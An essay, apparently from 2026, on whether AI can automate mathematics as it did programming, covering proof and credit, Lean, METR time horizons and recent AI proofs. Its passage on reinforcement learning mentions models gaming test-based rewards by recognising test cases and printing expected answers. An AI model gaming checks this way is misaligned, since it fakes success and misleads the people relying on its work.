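# Whether AI can automate mathematics as it has software, and what becomes of proof and credit

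## How mathematicians have judged proofs and given credit

Mathematicians look for new statements about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects, and prove that they are true. For most of history they worked with pen and paper, and from the 1970s they had some help from computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) changed that in the mid-2020s. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas 2026) reports that in 2026 AI systems solved a series of long-open problems, and that a counterexample found by machine methods refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. Programming had already changed in a similar way, and AI now writes a large part of the code that people used to write. How far mathematics can follow depends partly on what counts as a finished piece of mathematics and who gets the credit for it. Mathematicians had working answers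 to both questions before AI arrived, though they had revised them more than once and were still arguing about them.

### Statements and proofs

A conjecture is a precise statement that someone believes or proposes but that nobody has proved or disproved. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat noticed that the first five numbers of the form 2^(2^n) + 1, which are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are all prime. He conjectured that every number of this form is prime. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that the next one, 4,294,967,297, equals 641 times 6,700,417. Euler's number is a counterexample, a case in which a general statement fails, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove the statement.

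A theorem is a statement that has a proof. "The sum of two odd numbers is even" is a theorem, and its proof takes one line: two odd numbers have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, so their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number. This is an informal proof, an argument for human readers who fill in the routine steps themselves. The proofs in research papers are also informal but far longer, and steps that an expert calls routine may take an outsider weeks. A counterexample can refute one step of a proof without refuting the theorem. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) calls these counterexamples "local" and counterexamples to the whole conjecture "global".

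### How a result came to be accepted

Before AI, a new theorem usually went through a slow and fairly standard process. The author wrote a preprint, a paper made public before refereeing, and from the 1990s on usually posted it on the online archive arXiv. Talks at seminars and conferences followed. A journal editor then sent the paper to referees, normally one to three specialists, who took months and sometimes years to read it. If the theorem mattered, other people used it and found shorter proofs, and eventually someone put it in a textbook.

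Mathematicians often trusted a result before the referees had finished checking it. William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, described this in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. As a graduate student, he learned what counted as proved by watching which facts papers quoted without proof. When he doubted one, he asked around, and people could give him an argument or send him to someone who could. He also found published theorems that people in the field knew to be false. In his account, mathematical knowledge existed in the minds of a community, and the documents supported it.

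His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, which experts believed on the strength of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. Checking turned up a serious gap later that year. The experts had believed a flawed proof, but they were right about the approach, and Wiles closed the gap after about another year with Richard Taylor's help.

Sometimes mathematicians missed an error for much longer. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) recounts how two false proofs of the four-colour theorem, by Alfred Kempe in 1879 and Peter Guthrie Tait in 1880, each stood for eleven years. Still, the literature was unusually dependable. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn judged that papers in the core refereed journals were "nearly always sound". They argued that this reliability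 saves so much rechecking that it is probably the main reason mathematicians insist on rigour.

### How credit worked

Mathematicians credited whoever proved a theorem first, and a dated announcement or preprint could establish the claim. A second proof of the same result earned little credit unless it brought a new idea. Nobody yet needed a rule that authors must be human. Co-authors normally signed in alphabetical order, so readers could not tell from the order of names who had done most.

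Mathematicians cited sparingly, naming the results and ideas that a proof directly used but not the long line of earlier work behind them. They also left out whatever everyone in the field knew, some of which, Thurston noted, had never been written down. Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, sees citations as lighthouses that mark where understanding advanced, rather than as a way of settling a debt, and argues that a proof without them is hard for anyone to build on.

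All this affected mathematicians' careers. Thurston listed letters of recommendation, hiring, promotion, invitations to speak and prizes as parts of one "fiercely competitive system", in which mathematicians earned what he called "theorem-credits". The best-known prize is the Fields Medal, which is awarded every four years to mathematicians under forty. Teaching and explaining other people's ideas counted for much less.

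### Formal proof, Lean and mathlib

There is another way to establish that a proof is right. A formal proof is one written in a computer language so that a program can check every step. Harrison (2008) describes such a language as precise and artificial, with a fixed repertoire of permitted steps. The programs that check formal proofs, and help people to write them, are called proof assistants. Lean is the most widely used, and most Lean proofs build on mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. In Lean, with mathlib loaded, the theorem about odd numbers can look like this:

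```
theorem odd_plus_odd (m n : ℤ) : Odd m → Odd n → Even (m + n) := by
  rintro ⟨a, rfl⟩ ⟨b, rfl⟩
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by ring⟩
```

The first line states that for any whole numbers m and n, if both are odd, then m + n is even. The next line writes m as 2a + 1 and n as 2b + 1. The last line gives a + b + 1 as half the sum and uses `ring`, a mathlib procedure that proves identities of this sort, to do the algebra.

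Lean uses these lines to build a full derivation in which every step applies one of a few basic rules. A small program called the kernel then checks the derivation and rejects it if any step breaks a rule. The method that found the steps can be clumsy or unreliable, because the kernel checks the result. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has only a few hundred lines of code, with ten rules of inference and three axioms (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*). People can examine a program of that size very thoroughly.

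Lean's kernel cannot check that a theorem's statement means what its author intended. Collas retells how a team discovered, halfway through a project, that Lean had accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Functions in Lean return arbitrary "junk" values where they would normally be undefined (1 divided by 0 is 0, for instance), and this convention had changed what the statement meant. Someone who knows the mathematics still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it.

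### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians argued about machine proofs long before Lean. In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties when he noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours, and he asked whether this held for every map. *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (Thomas, 1998) recounts the later attempts to settle the question.

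Kempe's false proof contained the idea that eventually worked. If some maps need five colours, there is a smallest such map. Euler's formula implies that its regions have on average slightly fewer than six neighbours, so some region has five or fewer. Removing that region leaves a smaller map, which four colours must be enough to colour. Kempe then put the region back and tried to free a colour for it, if necessary by swapping two colours along a chain of regions. If this always succeeded, there could be no smallest map needing five colours, and so no such map at all. But when the region had five neighbours, Kempe needed two swaps in succession, and Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* (2008) that the first can disrupt the chain on which the second depends.

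In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, replaced the troublesome region with a long list of larger patches. They showed by hand that every smallest bad map contains at least one patch from the list, and by computer that no smallest bad map can contain any of them. Thomas puts the list at 1,476 patches, while other accounts give 1,834 or 1,936. The computing took about 1,200 hours.

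Some objectors wanted a proof that they could check. Nobody could verify the computer's part by hand. The human part included 400 pages on microfiche, and Thomas knew of nobody who had independently verified all of that part. Years after publication, the mathematician Morris Hirsch asked whether the theorem was proved in the same sense as older ones. He also passed on Oscar Lanford's rule, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), that anyone who relies on a computer must prove the program correct and understand how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system works. The suspicion was somewhat selective. Part of the human work was inspecting about ten thousand cases. Appel's thirteen-year-old daughter did much of this, and Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, remarks that nobody seemed bothered about errors there.

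Thomas and three colleagues tried to check the proof, gave up, and made their own, with 633 patches and far simpler rules for the human part. Others verified the new proof independently, but it still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier then formally proved that part of its code was correct, but his result relied on his own statement of what the code should do, which could itself be wrong. So he formalized the entire theorem in the proof assistant Coq, finishing in 2005, which left little reason to doubt that the theorem was correct.

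Other objectors had wanted to know why four colours suffice, and the formal proof changed little for them. Paul Halmos felt that humanity had learned "mighty little" from Appel and Haken. Paul Erdős would have preferred a proof without a computer but accepted theirs, since "beggars cannot be choosers"; *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes them both. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubt and reflected a desire to understand, which is still unmet. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a new proof posted in March 2026 is in some ways even more complicated than the earlier ones, although it yields a much faster way to colour maps. Formalizing a proof can also help understanding. Gonthier found that spelling out every step forced him to look for symmetries and simplifications, and this led him to some new mathematics about planar maps.

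### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They first reduced the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its near neighbours. They encoded each possible arrangement of neighbours as a graph, a network of points and lines, and had a computer list every graph that a counterexample could produce. Other programs then eliminated the graphs one at a time. The proof also used many inequalities, which the computer established by interval arithmetic, a method that carries guaranteed upper and lower bounds instead of rounded numbers.

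The *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field, appointed twelve referees to check the proof of the Kepler conjecture. They worked for years, found nothing seriously wrong, said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, and stopped because they were exhausted. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that nearly eight years passed between submission and full publication. According to Times Higher Education's *Full proof?*, the editors disagreed sharply over whether to declare their reservations and settled for a general policy instead. That policy, still on the Annals' *Editorial Board* page, has referees judge the human part of a proof in the traditional way. The computer part "may not be checked line-by-line"; instead, referees examine the steps the authors took to prevent errors.

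This changed what a referee's approval meant. Doron Zeilberger, a combinatorialist and champion of computer proofs, thought the editors' caution hypocritical. He pointed out in *Opinion 112* (2010) that the same journal had accepted a human proof after only a couple of months, and that proof turned out to be seriously flawed. In its *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017), the American Mathematical Society asked that independent researchers be able to examine all relevant calculations, and left the exact standard to each research community.

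Hales was so frustrated that he tried to bypass referees altogether. In 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to prove the conjecture formally, and an international team completed it in 2014. Hales estimated that it took twenty work-years and produced about half a million lines of code. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one. They had rebuilt the argument so thoroughly that Hales and colleagues could say the theorem was true, but not that the 1998 proof was free of errors. The team had checked the list of graphs in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and someone still had to translate the resulting statement by hand into HOL Light, which took it as an assumption. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project.

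Flyspeck gave the Kepler conjecture a far stronger guarantee than refereeing could, but it took more work than is feasible for an ordinary paper. Mathematicians also came to accept proofs that no human can read. In 2016 three computer scientists settled a problem about Pythagorean triples with a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a program checked. Paulson counts this as a proof without hesitation, because every step follows by logic. He contrasts it with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out, which has long had extensive numerical evidence that nobody accepted as proof.

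### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

The argument over credit in the 1990s began because many mathematical insights were arriving without proofs. Physicists, above all Edward Witten, were making striking predictions about pure mathematics using methods that nobody could justify rigorously. Jaffe and Quinn called such work "theoretical mathematics", by analogy with theoretical physics, with proof in the role of experiment.

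Jaffe and Quinn worried most about incentives. If a famous mathematician claims a theorem, sketches an argument and gets the credit, whoever then proves it gets almost none, because "filling in the details of a theorem by X" ranks far below "verifying a conjecture of X". So nobody does the work, nobody knows which results they can rely on, and the subject becomes what Jaffe and Quinn called a dead area. They cited the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. They also cited Thurston's geometrization theorem, which describes the possible shapes of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. No full proof had ever been published, and they wrote that for many people the theorem had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

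Jaffe and Quinn proposed that speculative work be labelled, with "conjecture" in place of "theorem", "predict" in place of "show", and preferably a warning in the title. Above all, they wanted a large part of the credit to go to whoever later supplied the rigorous proof.

The proposal drew many replies, collected in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994). Atiyah objected that conjectures deserve more credit than the proposal gave them. He cited W. V. D. Hodge, whose proof of his own theory of harmonic forms was faulty. Better analysts repaired it, but Hodge kept most of the credit because mathematicians valued the conception more. Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, pointed out that authors who go wrong generally believe they have a proof, and their referees may believe it too, in which case nobody would label the work as unproved. He also feared that allowing people to publish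 unproved claims would remove the pressure on the most inventive of them to find proofs, when they were the most likely to succeed.

Thurston rejected the terms of the debate, arguing that "what we are producing is human understanding," not a quota of theorems. He drew his evidence from two episodes in his own career. In the 1970s he proved one major theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a couple of years people were leaving the subject. Colleagues advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out." He believed that plenty of good questions remained, but his papers assumed a background that few readers had, and he had left too little credit for others to earn. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he instead mailed notes to about 1,200 people and explained his ways of thinking. He also delayed publishing proofs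 so that others could find and publish their own, and the field flourished.

This is one man's account of two fields, and Thurston was defending his own work against a printed criticism. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget this context. Armand Borel disliked Jaffe and Quinn's prescriptions but suspected that the lack of solid proofs had harmed Thurston's programme. Jaffe and Quinn replied, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, that Thurston had avoided the key issues, which were honest labelling and proof in the written record. They had a point, because people who want to use a theorem need to know whether it has a proof, even if they never learn the proof. Thurston acknowledges this in his essay.

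Thurston also wrote that formal proofs were, for the present, "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". AI software has since produced one for Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Math Scholar's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. Thurston expected someone to prove the general geometrization conjecture by a different route from his, and Grigori Perelman did so in preprints of 2002 and 2003 that he never sent to a journal. Several groups of mathematicians spent about three years writing out the details. The Fields Medal committee offered Perelman the prize for the proof, but he declined it.

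## Programming as the comparison: what made it automatable and whether proof is alike

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes to a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Williamson (2026) observed that AI had already changed the working lives of many software engineers and seemed to be doing the same to mathematicians. The comparison is natural because both groups write exact symbolic text in which one wrong character can invalidate the whole, and the same proof assistant can check the work of either. But mathematics shares only some of the features that made programming automatable.

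### How far the automation of programming has gone

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Fortune that its figure was between 70 and 90 per cent. Both companies sell AI coding tools. The share of lines is also a poor measure of how much of the work AI does, since a programmer can spend a day deciding on a change that takes ten lines.

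METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure the work itself. Its 50% time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced, is the time that people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

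P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t grows. When t equals h, the chance is one half. So a model with a horizon of ten hours fails half the tasks that take a person ten hours. The horizon measures human time, and the model itself usually finishes much sooner.

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) puts the horizon at two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with new tasks, some of which would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of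 Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR had to estimate most of the human times in the new set, because few people will take a week-long test. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

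AI looks much less impressive on everyday work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' tasks to estimate how long a task models could complete with an 80 per cent success rate. By Faisal's account, the estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while those from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high. The exact ratios deserve some caution because Naam was arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence and his OpenAI figure includes an adjustment, but OpenAI itself reported the same gap that week.

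Results also vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They passed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

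### What programmers still do

Agents at OpenAI do three days' work for each day's work by a human researcher, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who keep coding agents running all day, often several at once. People there still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

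In ordinary software companies, much of the work left to people is writing specifications. A specification states what a program must do, and someone settles it before anyone checks the program. If a shop wants to let customers cancel orders, for example, someone has to decide whether they can still cancel when the parcel is already on a van, and who pays for the return. An agent can suggest answers, but the shop bears the consequences.

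People also review code and maintain it for years. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, counts a model's solution as correct if it passes the project's automatic tests. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows*, when project maintainers reviewed solutions that had passed, they rejected half for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. The tests could not detect these problems because the code worked, but the maintainers were also considering whoever would have to change it next. Newer models may well write cleaner code than the ones in that comparison.

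### Why programming came first

Several features of programming made it unusually easy to automate:

- Results are cheap to check. A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the machine, rejects malformed code within seconds. A test suite then runs the code on cases with known answers and catches many of the remaining mistakes.
- Retries are cheap. A failed attempt costs some computing time and harms nobody, provided that nobody has released the code. The computing does add up: Udinmwen reports that some leading AI researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day.
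- Examples are abundant. Programmers had put hundreds of millions of projects online, often together with tests, bug reports and a full history of corrections.
- The work splits into parts. A large program consists of pieces with agreed inputs and outputs, and an agent can often repair one piece without understanding the others.
- Small errors are tolerable. Nearly all commercial software contains bugs, which companies fix after release, so an AI system that is sometimes wrong can still earn its keep.
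- Demand is large. Tens of millions of people write software, and their employers will pay for anything that makes them faster.

The ease of checking code probably matters most, because developers use the checks to train models as well as to catch the models' mistakes. Early language models learned to program by imitation, predicting the next piece of text in code that people had written. Reinforcement learning adds practice. In one common version, the model writes, say, sixteen solutions to a problem. A program tests each solution and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If four pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing solution scores 0.75 above the average and each failing one 0.25 below it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in the passing solutions more likely and those in the failing ones less likely, in proportion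 to these scores. It repeats this over many thousands of problems.

The model can learn without being shown a correct solution or told what went wrong. The method needs problems of the right difficulty, because if all sixteen attempts fail, or all sixteen pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. It also needs a check that is hard to cheat, because a model can learn to pass by writing programs that recognise the test cases and print the expected answers.

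A proof assistant can take the place of the test suite. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing formal proofs is among the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and suggested that automatic checking was one reason.

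Models do worse where nobody can check the answer quickly. METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast they are improving.

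### Proofs as programs

Proofs and programs are alike in a precise sense. In the 1930s the logician Haskell Curry noticed that the rules for combining functions match the rules of a simple logic, and in 1969 William Howard extended the match to a richer one. In the Curry–Howard correspondence, a statement corresponds to a type, which describes the kind of data a program takes or returns. A proof of the statement corresponds to a program of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

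Take the statement "if A and B, then B and A". Its proof receives a pair and returns the same pair in the opposite order. A programmer who wanted to swap two pieces of data would write the same thing, and in Lean the proof and the program look like this:

```
theorem and_swapped (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

def pair_swapped (A B : Type) : A × B → B × A :=
  fun p => ⟨p.2, p.1⟩
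```

In the theorem, A and B stand for statements, and h.1 and h.2 are the two halves of the pair h. The program is the same except that A and B stand for kinds of data. Lean checks the theorem by checking that the types fit together, much as a compiler does for a program.

The correspondence between programs and proofs is exact, but the type of an everyday program is usually a very weak statement. "Takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers" describes both a program that sorts the list and one that discards it and returns an empty list. To rule out the second program, someone has to write "returns the same numbers in increasing order" into the type, and most programmers never write types that specific. Two programs of the same type can also behave differently in ways that matter to users, whereas Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. That suits a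 person who only needs to know that the theorem holds, but it leaves out the differences between proofs that Thurston cared about.

People have used the same tools to verify mathematics and software for decades. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists two landmarks from 2005 in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq: Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, at about 60,000 lines, and CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly.

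Such proofs about software used to take far too much work for most projects. The best-known example, the proof of a small operating-system core called seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), an average of almost one and a half million per library.

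The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Such testing can only sample the possible inputs, whereas the proofs cover every input up to a set size and show, for example, that a test program cannot crash with a memory error on any of them. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases it had to patch the code before it could prove anything.

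This is strong evidence that proof is like programming, because the same skill that produces proofs in mathematics produced something that software companies want. But the theorems involved were of a convenient kind. "This program never makes a memory error" means much the same for every library, so nobody had to work out in detail what each one was supposed to do. An image-decoding library could meet that standard and still get all the colours wrong.

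Formal mathematics meets most of the conditions that made programming automatable. The proof checker Lean verifies proofs more reliably than any test suite verifies programs, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Long proofs split into lemmas, intermediate theorems that a model can prove one at a time. Lean rejects any proof that contains an error, but it does so before anyone relies on the proof, so errors do little damage. Training examples were scarce, since Lean's main library, mathlib, had only about two million lines in 2025, a tiny amount next to the world's public code. However, models can now write their own examples, and Lean rejects the incorrect ones.

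### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

Computer scientists argued about whether programming and proof are alike long before AI could do either. In 1979, many researchers hoped that programmers would soon prove their programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems. That year, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that this hope rested on a mistake about mathematics.

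De Millo, Lipton and Perlis pointed out that a proof on paper does not make a theorem certain, since published proofs are sometimes wrong. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere, which would probably expose a serious mistake. Colleagues do this only because they find the proof interesting. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a proof that a program meets its specification can never earn the same kind of trust, because it is very long and almost entirely dull, and nobody will explain it to a colleague or use its ideas on another problem.

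They also objected that the specification of a real program is itself long and complicated, so it can be wrong too, and that programmers change their programs constantly, so someone would have to keep redoing the proofs. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, called an early version of the article "a political pamphlet from the middle ages".

Their description of how mathematicians come to believe things is close to Thurston's and is still accurate. Their conclusion about programs no longer holds, because it assumed that people would have to do the checking, and a kernel can now check proofs far too long for a person. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the Lean proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, which has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody is going to read all of it, yet Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading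 a multi-year effort to formalize the same theorem, called it an "extraordinary" achievement. Readers need to trust the kernel and the statement, and the statement fits on one line. Their trust in the kernel is partly social, since it depends on many people having examined and used it, but the same scrutiny supports every Lean proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy case, though, because mathematicians had believed it for thirty years and everyone agreed on what it meant. The objection about specifications is harder to answer. When Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude to formalize a result in its field, people had to check the definitions and theorem statements by hand against the original paper. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing these was harder than writing the proofs and became the main human bottleneck. Most of the time was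 spent revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them. This is one project at one company, but it fits the story of a team of mathematicians who discovered that Lean had accepted a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Constant change matters less than it did in 1979. Lean proofs can break when someone changes a library they depend on, but a model that can write a proof can usually be used to repair one.

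### What people want from a theorem

Most mathematics is still informal, and informal proofs have no test suite. Passing five thousand tests probably makes a program good enough to sell, but it doesn't prove a conjecture. Fermat tested his conjecture about primes on five cases, and it failed on the sixth. To train a model on informal mathematics, developers can use problems with a known final answer, but a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. They can also have a second model grade the argument, but that model makes mistakes too, and training then rewards bad arguments that it wrongly accepts. Formalizing everything would avoid this, but it would require the kind of work on definitions that held up Succinct.

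People value a program mainly for what it does, and hardly anyone who uses a spreadsheet has read its code, whereas mathematicians often value a theorem for what they learn from its proof. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the human part of mathematics is the capacity to judge, imagine and understand, and not merely the ability to compute or prove. That seems right as a description of what mathematicians want. It would need evidence as a prediction about what machines will fail to do, and the essay's closing argument is more about what mathematicians ought to care about.

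The contrast between programming and proof is easy to exaggerate. An engineer who needs a guaranteed limit on an error uses a theorem much as they would use software, without caring why it holds. And the maintainers who rejected working code wanted to be able to understand it. But a software company can sell code that none of its customers understand, while a pure mathematician has usually achieved little if nobody learns anything from the theorem.

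Very few people pay for theorems. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) says academic mathematicians have jobs mostly because of teaching. Some students enjoy mathematics enough to study it for a degree, but more importantly, engineering, business and computer science departments need mathematics courses for their own students. Universities have long supported research alongside this teaching. Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, worries that AI could shrink the demand for those courses, since it can already do the homework. So automating mathematics could hurt mathematicians' livelihoods even if no company ever wanted to buy what they prove.

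### Why companies work on mathematics anyway

Companies have nevertheless put a lot of money into it. Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for formal proofs, announced in November 2025 that it had raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Axiom, a newer rival, raised $64 million in its first funding round that autumn. Investors presumably did not expect to earn this back by selling results in number theory.

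Mathematics attracts AI developers partly because it is a good place to train and test models. It has endless problems at every level of difficulty, and a machine can check the answers to many of them. Developers hope that a model that learns to reason through a long proof will reason better elsewhere. It is still unclear how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work, and Newsroom America presents this as the central question in METR's November results.

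Proofs about software are a more direct way to make money. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI which can prove theorems could make software verification cheap enough to use widely, so that security would no longer depend on racing to patch the next weakness. Galois sells verification and so has a financial interest in this claim, but Anthropic's 123 libraries suggest the idea is sound. AI also creates some of the demand for verification, since there is now far more code to review, and Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

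Proving a famous conjecture is also good publicity for an AI company, because a correct proof is hard to dismiss and everyone knows that people had failed to find one. *Lessons from Chess* (2026) observes that AI companies, while promoting their products, have unintentionally increased public interest in mathematics. Popular podcasts that used to invite political commentators have started inviting mathematicians.

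These motives do not always suit the mathematicians whose problems the companies take up. In 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began a project with the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska to formalize her proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. Volunteers joined, as did several start-ups that wanted to test their products. One of them, Math Inc., contributed openly in November 2025 and then went quiet. A few months later Hariharan learned that the company had secretly finished the formalization with its AI agent, Gauss. Another mathematician called this "drive-by proving".

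Avigad, who tells the story, considers the finished formalization "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and to build libraries that others could use. AI-generated proofs tend to be long-winded and to serve only the task at hand, and the team feared that nobody would tidy this one up once Math Inc. had declared the job done. The company agreed to credit the team properly and to help bring the code up to the project's standards. It then verified the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions without further input from the team.

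## A doctoral-level problem solved in two hours: routine research and training

The closest mathematical equivalent of routine programming may be the problem that a supervisor gives to a new doctoral student. Nobody has solved it, but it is close to known results and can probably be solved in a few weeks. In spring 2026 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics (the mathematics of finite structures), gave OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some problems like this from a paper by Mel Nathanson. Gowers expected some to be fairly easy, because authors who pose many questions at once rarely have time to think hard about each.

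### Gowers's test

If A is a set of k whole numbers, its sumset, A + A, is the set of distinct totals made by adding any two members of A, or a member to itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} gives seven totals, the fewest possible for four numbers, and {0, 1, 4, 6} gives ten, the most possible. For a set of k numbers, the sumset can have any size from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown that sets of numbers between 0 and 2^k − 1 are enough to produce all these sizes, and he asked whether a smaller range would do.

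ChatGPT took 17 minutes to find a construction whose range grows only in proportion to k². When k is 20, 2^k is over a million and k² is 400. No slower growth is possible, because the range must be wide enough to fit k(k + 1)/2 different totals. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, attributes the improvement to ChatGPT's choice of set. Nathanson's argument in effect uses powers of 2, whose pairwise totals are all different but which grow very fast. ChatGPT used a well-known, much denser kind of set whose pairwise totals are also all different.

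Gowers then considered totals of h numbers at a time. Here N(h,k) is the smallest N such that sets of k numbers between 0 and N produce every possible size for the set of totals. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had shown that for any fixed h, N(h,k) grows at most exponentially in k. ChatGPT's first attempt lowered this bound to an exponential in k^α, for any α above 1/2. Its second attempt made the bound polynomial, meaning at most a fixed power of k.

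Rajagopal had controlled the sizes of his sumsets with geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64. If the set also contains 0, then 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, and such coincidences reduce the number of different totals. But geometric series grow exponentially. ChatGPT started instead with numbers u₁, u₂, … whose short sums never coincide by accident, and added the multiples 4u₁, 4u₂, …. Each u still produces a coincidence, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0, so the new set has about half as many coincidences as a geometric series of the same length, and none of its numbers has to be very large. From this Rajagopal worked out a bound of about k^(10h³). For h = 3 that is k^270, while the true exponent could be as low as 3.

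The work on N(h,k) took just under two hours, with 39 minutes spent on the mathematics and 79 on writing it up. Gowers compared the result to "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". The result relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas, but a student would have needed a good deal of time to understand his paper and find where it was wasteful. Rajagopal thought the first improvement was routine, but he called the main idea of the second original and clever, and said he would have been proud to come up with it after a week or two.

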